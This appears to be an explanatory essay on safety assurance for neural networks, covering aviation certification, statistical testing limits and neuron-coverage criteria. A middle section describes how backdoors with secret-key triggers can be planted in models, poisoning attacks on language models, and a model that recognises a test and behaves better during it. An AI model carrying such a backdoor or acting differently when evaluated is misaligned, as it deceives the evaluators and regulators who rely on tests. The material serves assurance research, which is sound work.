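# Looking inside neural networks for safety assurance: evidence from the parts, the component and the whole system

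## The component, its parts and the system around it

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers, which are set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. Engineers use neural networks to find runways in camera images, spot other aircraft and sort medical scans. When a mistake could hurt somebody, an assessor has to decide whether the network is safe enough to use. The assessor can run black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, or can add white-box analysis, which also uses the numbers inside. People disagree about how much white-box analysis adds, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what is inside a network.

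### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. In the middle it has two neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is y = h1 + h2.

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and in this design replaces a negative sum with zero. In h1 the weights are 1 and −1; in h2 they are 1 and 1, with a bias of −1. People usually count biases among the weights. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer.

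If x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.2, then h1 is 0.4. The sum inside h2 is −0.2, so h2 is 0 and y is 0.4. The values of h1 and h2, 0.4 and 0, are the two neurons' activations for this input. The activations change with the input, but the weights stay the same.

Even this toy network has a property that neither neuron has alone. Whenever both activations are above zero, the two formulas add up to y = 2·x1 − 1, so the output doesn't depend on x2. Someone who studied only h1 would correctly report that it falls as x2 rises, but would be wrong to expect the output to fall too.

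Working networks repeat this construction many times. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, write that these networks have millions to billions of parameters, which they consider at least as important as the code that runs the network. They add that if training and operation are both deterministic, the output depends on only five things: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the trained network, and the current input. The first four are fixed once the network is in service.

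### A runway detector on a landing aircraft

A neural network is usually one component of a larger system. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a camera-based system that helps an aircraft land. Two of the three researchers worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo flights. A neural network finds the runway in each camera image and outputs the positions of its four corners, with a measure of uncertainty. Conventional software does the rest. One program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners, and another tracks the corners from frame to frame. A health monitor checks whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the corners make geometric sense and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. The aircraft also compares the result with satellite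 and radio guidance before the flight controls act on it.

The component is the network plus the data processing it needs to run. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft from SAE International and EUROCAE, calls this unit an ML constituent and treats it as a single entity for assurance. The system is the whole landing function, including the camera, the monitor, the flight controls and whoever supervises them. A part is anything smaller than the component, down to a single neuron.

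An assessor can ask a different safety question at each of these levels. For a part, the question might be whether a group of neurons reacts to runway edges or to any long straight line. For the component, it might be how often the detector misses a runway across the weather, times of day and approach angles of its operational domain. For the system, it is whether the aircraft lands safely. The answers can conflict. A runway missed in one frame may do no harm if the tracker carries on from the frame before, and a perfect detection may still lead to considerable harm if the software holds the wrong calibration for the camera.

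Durand and colleagues stopped a simulated test of their detector early, after 33 iterations of the algorithm that picks the test conditions, so that they would have a failure to discuss. The test estimated the probability of failure at 5.8 in 1,000, above the target of 1 in 10,000 per approach. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well enough. This would not change any of the network's weights.

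That target came from a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the functions, work out how each could fail and how bad the result would be, and assign each function an assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. The analysis rated "runway not detected" as a major failure, Level C, because other sources of guidance and several checks back up the detector. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the European regulator does not then lower the assigned level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

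### Why conventional safety software gets opened

Aviation has long inspected the inside of ordinary code, under a document called DO-178, so the practice did not begin with neural networks. Holloway and Graydon (2018) trace the document's history in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, the American regulator. DO-178 was first issued in 1982 and completely rewritten in 1992 as DO-178B. The current version, DO-178C, was finished in 2011 as an update of DO-178B. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA tells applicants to satisfy every objective that DO-178C lists for the level of their software.

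Much of the method is tracing, which requires every line of code to lead back to a requirement and every requirement to lead forward to code. At Level A, the trace runs from system requirements through high-level and then low-level software requirements to source code. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that code that traces to no requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

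Testers then write their tests from the requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives several reasons why such tests are not enough. The requirements may leave out some of what the program does, or describe it too coarsely. Programmers also make choices that testers cannot guess. For example, if the requirement is to set x to twice y, one programmer might write y + y and another might divide y by 0.5. Finally, tests written from requirements cannot rule out that the code does something nobody required.

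While the requirement-based tests run, a tool records which code they reach, a measurement called structural coverage. Unreached code needs an explanation, which may be a forgotten test, a gap in the requirements or code that should not exist. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. A tester who wrote tests from the code would never notice a requirement that the programmer had forgotten to implement.

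Some coverage criteria are stricter than others. Suppose the health monitor rejects a detection if A or B holds, where A means "confidence too low" and B means "position has jumped". A and B are conditions, and the expression "A or B" is a decision. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests, such as one with A true and B false and one with both false. Those tests would still pass if the programmer had left B out. Testing with both true and then both false also gives each condition both values, but those tests would still pass if the programmer had written "A and B" instead of "A or B".

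Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, removes the ambiguity. The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, produce both outcomes of every decision, give every condition both values, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay fixed. For "A or B", three tests are enough: both false, only A true, and only B true. The first test differs from each of the others in only one condition, and changing that condition changes the outcome. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

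DO-178C requires MC/DC only at Level A. The table lists the coverage rules alongside the example failures that Durand and colleagues give for a landing aircraft.

| Level | Effect of failure | Example | Permitted per approach | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Wrong pitch angle | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Wrong latitude | 1 in 10,000,000 | Statement and decision |
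| C | Major | Runway not detected | 1 in 10,000 | Statement |
| D | Minor | | | None |
| E | None on safety | | | None |

Some in the industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and had little to do with safety. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested this on about 6,000 lines of code that keep a scientific satellite, HETE-2, pointing the right way. They ran black-box tests, measured coverage, and then wrote more tests for whatever the first ones had not covered. One fault was in how the software checked whether the solar paddles were open. Older code recorded "deployed" as the number 1, while newer code used four bits, one for each paddle, and a few places still checked for the 1. With the paddles open, the software therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia, but these were so close to the right ones that the black-box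 simulations had looked normal.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that they studied only one program, and plain decision coverage could also have caught the paddle fault. Still, a round of black-box testing had missed the fault because the outputs looked right.

### What learned weights do to the trace

If training had produced the −1 in h2 of the small network, we could not trace it to a particular requirement. We could say only that, together with all the other numbers, it kept the errors on the training examples low. Durand and colleagues describe the same difficulty in full-size networks. A model may have millions of parameters, and different subsets of them matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow one parameter through to the result. The parameters come from data, not from physics or a requirement.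 The intermediate layers build up representations that engineers cannot match to requirements either.

Structural coverage also breaks down, though less visibly. The code that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. The single input worked out above, 0.6 and 0.2, runs all of it. Because one sum was positive and the other negative, that input also takes the loop's only real decision both ways. One test therefore achieves full coverage, including MC/DC, but establishes almost nothing about y. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. Researchers have since proposed criteria that count neurons instead of lines of code.

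Because developers cannot trace requirements through to code in a neural network, attention has moved to the data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. On this view, developers would have to trace the training data to a requirement before they could trace a weight to it.

Durand and colleagues conclude, more radically, that approval should rest on measured performance, as it does for hardware, without any inspection of the network's internals. They argue that there are too many network designs, changing too fast, for anyone to certify each one, and that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance and some safety. They accept that knowledge of the inner layers might help with debugging or after an accident. Their case that inspection is impractical and would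 sacrifice performance is strong, but their case that nothing is lost by skipping it is weaker. They give no reason to think that faults like the one with the solar paddles, where the internals were wrong but the output looked plausible, are any rarer in learned weights than in written code.

### Safety cases and the ladder of access

A safety case is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Holloway and Graydon list its ingredients as claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. For the runway detector, a claim might be that the system lands the aircraft safely by day at a list of named airports. Test results and the hazard analysis would be evidence, the airports and the daylight would be context, and a correctly calibrated camera would be an assumption. The argument, which is the ingredient people most easily leave out,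 has to explain why this evidence supports that claim.

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the safety case implicit in DO-178C. They found that in many places neither the standard nor its companion volume explains why the listed evidence should be enough. They also found that the safety case depends on a separate safety assessment and on the system requirements being right. Code that correctly implements a bad requirement is still dangerous, so even the closest reading of the code can't show that it is safe without a judgement about the whole system.

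The evidence an assessor can put into a safety case also depends on the access the developer gives. This access can be divided into four levels.

| Rung | What it gives for the small network |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | For inputs 0.6 and 0.2 the answer is 0.4 |
| Documents | What the network is for, how the developer trained it, how it did in the developer's own tests |
| Activations or gradients | h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0; a slight rise in x1 raises y by the same amount, and a slight rise in x2 lowers it |
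| Full weights and training data | The formulas themselves, from which it follows that y never exceeds 1; whether any training example resembled this input |

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input or weight changes slightly. The levels of access do not nest perfectly. Anyone who has the weights can compute activations and gradients but may know nothing about the training data, as is common with models whose weights are free to download.

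The methods that can be used depend on the level of access to a network. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that solver-based proofs of a network's behaviour need its complete architecture and weights, while most commercial models are closed. EASA suggests that aviation authorities decide early what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review themselves.

Two questions remain open. The first is what looking inside a network adds to testing it, given that the old reasons for looking inside software still seem good but the old tools for doing so no longer work. The second is whether safety can be judged at the level of the parts, the component or the whole system. Durand and colleagues answer that "safety is an emergent system property, not a component property", yet their detector has its own level and failure target to meet.

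## What testing from the outside can and cannot establish

Durand and colleagues allow their runway detector at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. A tester who never looks inside the detector can only run it and count the failures. The best possible result is no failures, but how strongly would that show that the detector meets the limit?

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the detector fails with probability p on each approach, whatever happened on the approaches before. The chance that it gets through n approaches without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this chance drops to 5%, a detector with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely produce a clean record, and the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

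n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

since ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. For 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, n is about 30,000 approaches. For one failure in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners, it is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. If one failure turns up along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p.

Xwing's cargo airline makes more than 400 flights a week. Suppose every flight carried the detector, switched on but not controlling anything, and counted as one approach.

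| Level | Target per approach | Failure-free approaches needed | Time at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 weeks |
| B | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | About 1,400 years |
| A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | About 144,000 years |

So a small airline could reach the Level C target by counting alone. Durand and colleagues kept back 3,488 real images for certification, but these come from only nine flights. Nine approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 28%. The images cannot be counted as separate tests, because those from one landing share the same runway, weather and light.

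Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about ordinary software. They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still need 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. A system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could be tested in 16 days, but a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.

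Butler and Finelli also looked at two ways around the problem. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly debugging has reduced failures. For one program, the fitted trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to show up. The second is to have three teams each write the program and have the aircraft follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, nobody can check independence by experiment, because that would take as long as testing the whole system.

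Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one reason why versions fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two runway detectors trained on similar images would probably both have trouble with the same badly lit runway. A camera and a satellite receiver have less in common, so they are better backups for each other.

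The 3/p rule assumes that test conditions occur in the same proportions as in use, that one test does not influence another, and that the system does not change. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, adopt all three assumptions for neural networks but treat them as open problems. They expect dependence between tests to matter little when failures are rare, but they consider changes in the conditions of use a major difficulty. Retraining breaks the third assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the damage it may do. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the count of tests has to start again.

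### Starting with more than ignorance

Could an assessor get by with fewer tests by using what else is known about the system? Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a problem of updating beliefs. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor has no strong initial belief about a system's reliability, 1,000 hours of testing without failure give an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing. A strong initial belief shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In one example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million more or less from the start.

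They found no good source for such a belief. Even if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is only (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. They thought mathematical proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood programs, but in 1993 they knew of no such case. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but not dramatically.

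Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful. Their assessor needs only a partial belief, such as a stated confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, based on how the developers built, trained and verified the network. The calculation uses the worst case for everything this belief leaves open, then updates the belief with the test results. White-box analysis could contribute to this statistical argument by supporting the initial belief. The hard part would be showing that a particular finding about the weights justifies a particular number.

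According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking how regulators should interpret the expensive analyses used to authorise operation when these "are so often wrong" about how improbable accidents are.

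### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

A car maker might test a vision system on roads where snow is rare and then sell the car to somebody who drives in snow every day. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly such testing can mislead. The paper considers an unsafe model that misbehaves only when some trigger is present and otherwise produces the same outputs as a safe one. The trigger appears in at most a fraction ε of test inputs but in at least a fraction δ of inputs in use. L is the extra harm when it appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also fit this description.

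Srivastava first considers a passive tester, who draws m test inputs at random and looks at the outputs. The probability of never meeting the trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and a tester who never meets it can't tell the two models apart. Any method of estimating the risk in use must therefore be wrong, for at least one of the models, by an average of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If the trigger appears in 1 test input in 10,000 and the tester runs 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If it appears in half of all inputs in use and always does the maximum harm, the two models differ in risk by at least 0.5, and the average error is at least 0.11. For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 tests, by the 3/p rule with the trigger rate in place of the failure rate.

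An adaptive tester chooses each input in the light of earlier answers. To defeat this tester, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that no choice is better than a blind guess. The bound on the error becomes

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

In the same example this is only about 0.00002. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the risk that testing could misjudge is small. Srivastava needs cryptography to make a trigger both common in use and impossible to find, so that only someone with a secret key can construct the trigger inputs. The proof also requires that the tester cannot compute the check the model uses to recognise these inputs. Someone with the weights might well be able to compute the check if they could find it.

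A tester who thinks of a natural condition such as snow can find it and test in it, because no secret key hides it. For natural conditions, the passive bound is therefore mostly an argument for choosing test conditions better. Srivastava also says that the results concern worst cases and do not show that ordinary trained models hide such triggers.

The paper recommends looking inside as a way around these limits, but its mathematics gives little support for this. In its white-box theorem, the assessor has inputs sampled from actual use and a probe that reads from the network whether the trigger is present. The probe's quality, γ, is 1 if it never errs and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Under the theorem, estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, using a probe of quality 0.8, takes about 62,000 inputs from use and as many from testing. Even a perfect probe would need more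 than 39,000. But an assessor who has inputs from use can run the model on them, score the outputs and average the scores. By the standard bound that the paper relies on, this takes about 740 inputs.

The advantage in the theorem therefore comes entirely from the samples of actual use, not from the probe. A probe might still help where nobody can tell whether an output was harmful, because the assessor could use it to count how often the trigger appears. But the assessor would also need to know how much harm the trigger does, and with a trigger rate of 1 in 10,000, the 62,000 test inputs would contain only about six examples. The formula for this step is also wrong as printed. If the true loss is 0.1 on every input and the probe is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and 81% of triggers, the formula gives a loss of 0.1225 on triggers.

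### Faults that somebody hides on purpose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest developer. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anybody with a secret key change the decision by making a very small change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The firm can then sell approvals to the bank's customers. The paper gives three ways to build such a backdoor.

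| Construction | Defeats output tests? | Defeats inspection of the weights? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any model | Yes | Not proved | One-way functions exist |
| Network of random cosine features | Yes | Yes | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random network with one hidden layer | Yes | Yes | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the signature construction, the firm adds a checking routine that runs alongside the original model. The routine treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the original model's output. Without the key, even a tester who has the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. But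 Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the routine, so an inspector may be able to detect it without being able to trigger it.

The other two constructions hide even that. Both use networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The firm runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. In the cosine network, adding the secret pattern to an input flips every feature and so reverses the decision. Distinguishing the altered numbers from correctly drawn ones is as hard as a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that modern cryptography relies on. The construction with one hidden layer uses neurons like h1 and h2 in the small network.

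These proofs cover only efficient methods, and they hold only if the underlying problems really are hard. The two constructions that defeat inspection also have practical weaknesses. In practice, developers usually go on to train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive this. In the cosine network, anyone who sees a single altered input alongside the original can work out the key. The client can also defend against a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm used them, or it could add noise to every input, which works if the backdoor makes only small changes to inputs.

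*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of backdoor cannot have this protection. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples with false labels, and the model learns the trigger from them. If the training procedure can learn the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. Both the attack and the reconstruction of the trigger worked when the trigger was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

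Kaneko assumes that the defender has full access to the model, but the central argument hardly uses this access, because the defender retrains using labelled examples instead of identifying the trigger from the weights. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide such examples. As in Srivastava's theorem, the result depends mostly on knowing which inputs cause trouble.

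An aviation authority that trusts the developer has more reason to worry about accidental faults than about hidden keys. The cryptographic results concern faults that someone has hidden deliberately, so they are little guide to how hard accidental ones are to find. If the developer may be hostile, the results are evidence against relying on either testing or inspection, and the client has to control how the model is trained.

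### The case for staying outside

Durand and colleagues make a good case for approving a network on its measured performance alone. Testing measures the failure rate, which is the quantity used in the hazard analysis. The same test also works on successive networks, whereas the proof tools they reviewed could not handle networks of realistic size. The FAA has also explored a black-box approach to neural networks.

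Durand and colleagues measure the failure rate with a method from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), which Moss, one of the three, co-wrote. The method describes the operational domain with a few numbers, which in the runway example are the angle of descent and the distance from the runway. A simulator draws the view for one pair of values, and the detector either finds the runway or misses it. A statistical model called a surrogate uses the results so far to predict how likely a miss is at every other angle and distance. The algorithm uses these predictions to decide where to test next. Finally, it estimates the failure rate by averaging the surrogate's predictions, giving more weight to conditions that occur more often in flight.

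The surrogate could produce an estimate from 33 iterations, when the 3/p rule requires 30,000 approaches, because it assumes that the detector behaves similarly in similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini reject such assumptions for software, where a tiny change in input can completely change the output. The assumption is more reasonable for a detector whose performance declines gradually with distance, although Durand and colleagues note that small changes to an image can produce large changes in a network's output. The surrogate also leaves out any condition that nobody expressed as a number, so a map of angle and distance will not show whether the detector fails when a hangar's shadow falls across the runway.

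The estimate and the target are also in different units. Each simulated test is one view from one position, so the estimate of 5.8 in 1,000 is the chance of a miss at a random point on the approach. The target is a rate per approach, which includes many views. Durand and colleagues suggest flying some of the chosen test points for real, to check both the simulator and the predicted boundary between success and failure. That would catch errors in either one, but not a condition that the simulated tests left out. Recording 30,000 representative approaches with a frozen network would take longer but require far fewer assumptions.

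*Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy and Perl, proposes a sampling-based certificate for AI systems in general. A public authority first decides what failure rate is acceptable and which disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then applies two statistical tools. The first, RoMA, takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. The second, gRoMA, averages the results over many images from one category, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin for sampling error.

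RoMA does well in small tests. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system that may fail only once in a billion hours, and they report no measurements for it. On a bell curve, a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the middle, while a thousand samples seldom reach much beyond three, so RoMA would have to extrapolate beyond its data. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

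The margin gRoMA adds is a bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is safe but very cautious when failures are rare. Levy and Perl say developers can use the inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure. For a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 billion billion images, even if every measured failure probability were zero, whereas counting failures would take 4.6 billion tests. At the runway detector's target of 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, gRoMA would need about 150 million images instead of 30,000.

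The certificate covers only the disturbances that the authority has listed. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and suggest a monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe state when conditions fall outside the list. gRoMA also leaves out ordinary errors. It examines only images that the network already classifies correctly, so a braking system that missed one pedestrian in ten in clear images could still get an excellent score.

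## Measuring which internal parts the tests have exercised

A single input can run all of a network's code, so since 2017 researchers have measured coverage by counting the neurons, or combinations of neurons, that the tests exercise. The runway detector's testers could use a good count to see when their images had left some of its learned behaviour untested.

### Counting neurons and patterns

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) defined neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs reached 100% of the code every time, but neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was only 0.3% to 33.1%.

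On the small network from the first section, neuron coverage with a threshold of zero is very easy to satisfy. The single input (0.9, 0.5) sets both h1 and h2 to 0.4, so coverage is already 100%. A stricter criterion would demand every combination of neurons on and off. Four inputs achieve that:

| Input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
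| (0.6, 0.9) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose y must never exceed 0.9. All four tests pass, yet (1, 0) gives y = 1. So does (1, 0.5), which switches on the same two neurons as the first test. Whenever both are on, y equals 2·x1 − 1, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so one test cannot show how high it goes. About 5% of all possible inputs break the requirement. Four inputs picked at random would have a 19% chance of including one of these, and 56 would have a 95% chance. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports the same weakness in practice, having found new corner-case behaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

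Covering every on/off pattern is also infeasible for larger networks, because n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns. One network that Pei and colleagues tested, which recognizes handwritten digits, has 268 neurons and so up to about 4.7 × 10⁸⁰ patterns, though many of them may never occur.

### Finer criteria

*DeepGauge* (2018) looks at how strongly each neuron responds. K-multisection coverage divides the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts the regions above and below that range that the tests reach, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.

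Suppose the training activations of h1 and h2 both ranged from 0 to 1, and each range is split into k = 3 sections. The four tests reach the lower two sections of each neuron, which is four of the six sections. Adding (0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9) reaches the other two, and y is 0.7 both times, so coverage is complete and every test still passes. With 20 sections per neuron, full coverage would require a test that pushes h1 to at least 0.95, which would expose the violation. But with 1,000 sections per neuron, a setting that researchers have used, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons would have about 94 million sections to cover. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a criterion based on paths through the network, notes that coarse criteria miss some of the decision logic, while fine ones need a huge number of inputs.

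*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two inputs cover this pair if both neurons switch on or off between them and no other neuron in the first neuron's layer switches. The output of the small network cannot switch because it never drops below zero. For such cases, the paper offers a variant that requires a large change in the second neuron's value instead of a switch, and the tester decides what counts as large.

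Suppose a change of 0.3 in y counts as large. From (0.9, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1), h1 stays on, h2 turns off and y falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which covers the effect of h2. From (0.5, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5), h2 stays off, h1 turns off and y falls from 0.4 to 0, which covers the effect of h1. So three of the four tests already satisfy this version of MC/DC, but the violation remains hidden.

In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed a different measure, surprise adequacy, which is how unusual the network's activations on a test input are compared with its activations on the training data. The distance-based version takes the input's activations in one layer and finds the training example of the same class with the closest activations. The surprise is the distance to that example divided by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of another class. A likelihood-based version estimates how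 probable the input's activations are, given the training data. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

The small network has no classes, but plain distance is enough to illustrate the idea. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both break the requirement, but only (1, 0) would be surprising if the four inputs in the table were the training data. Its activations would be 0.6 away from their nearest neighbour, while the activations for (1, 0.5) would be only 0.14 away from those for (0.9, 0.5).

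Finally, Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed neural coverage, or NLC, in 2023. It has no thresholds or sections to choose. It measures how widely the activations in a layer spread over a test set, and how far pairs of neurons rise and fall together. For a layer of m neurons, with cov for covariance,

NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

and the total for the network is the sum over its layers. For the middle layer of the small network, the four tests give about 0.025.

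### Early successes and what produced them

Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their tool, DeepXplore, takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It uses gradients to change the input, aiming both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The tool looks for errors by comparing the networks' outputs, so nobody has to label the new inputs. Restrictions on the changes, such as altering only the lighting, keep the inputs realistic. DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

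The search for disagreement found most of the errors without help from the coverage goal. In three comparisons, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 images of handwritten digits with and without that goal. Adding it raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The altered images also differed from the originals by 7% to 30% more on average. Pei and colleagues count this as greater diversity, which they prefer to many versions of the same error. But they measure diversity by the total change in pixel values, so the increase may reflect bigger changes to the images rather than more kinds of fault.

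The experiments of Sun and colleagues leave a similar doubt. They generated tests for ten digit-reading networks, each at least 97% accurate, and covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs under their criterion closest to MC/DC. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that its label should stay the same, but which the network labels differently. The generator also looked for the smallest change that would satisfy the criterion. Searching for small changes is itself a way to find adversarial examples, so the criterion may not be what exposed them.

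### Holding the number of tests fixed

Much of the early evidence that coverage responds to errors had a simpler flaw. Researchers added adversarial examples to a test set and saw coverage rise, but Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that adding any inputs would tend to raise it. In their experiment, 5,000 ordinary photographs gave one image classifier a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding another 5,000 ordinary photographs raised it to 64.5%, while adding 5,000 adversarial ones instead raised it to 63.8%.

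Their main experiment therefore compared test sets of equal size, across nine combinations of network and dataset that included image classifiers, steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each network and each method of making adversarial inputs, they built 500 test sets, each mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and checked whether sets with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if coverage always rises with the adversarial share and −1 if it always falls, and classed values of 0.4 or more as at least moderate.

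In 29 comparisons with sets of 1,000 inputs, k-multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs only once, and a negative one 13 times. Strong activation coverage did best among the criteria that count neurons, with five moderate or stronger positive correlations. The results were generally no better when Chen and colleagues instead used the share of inputs that the network got wrong.

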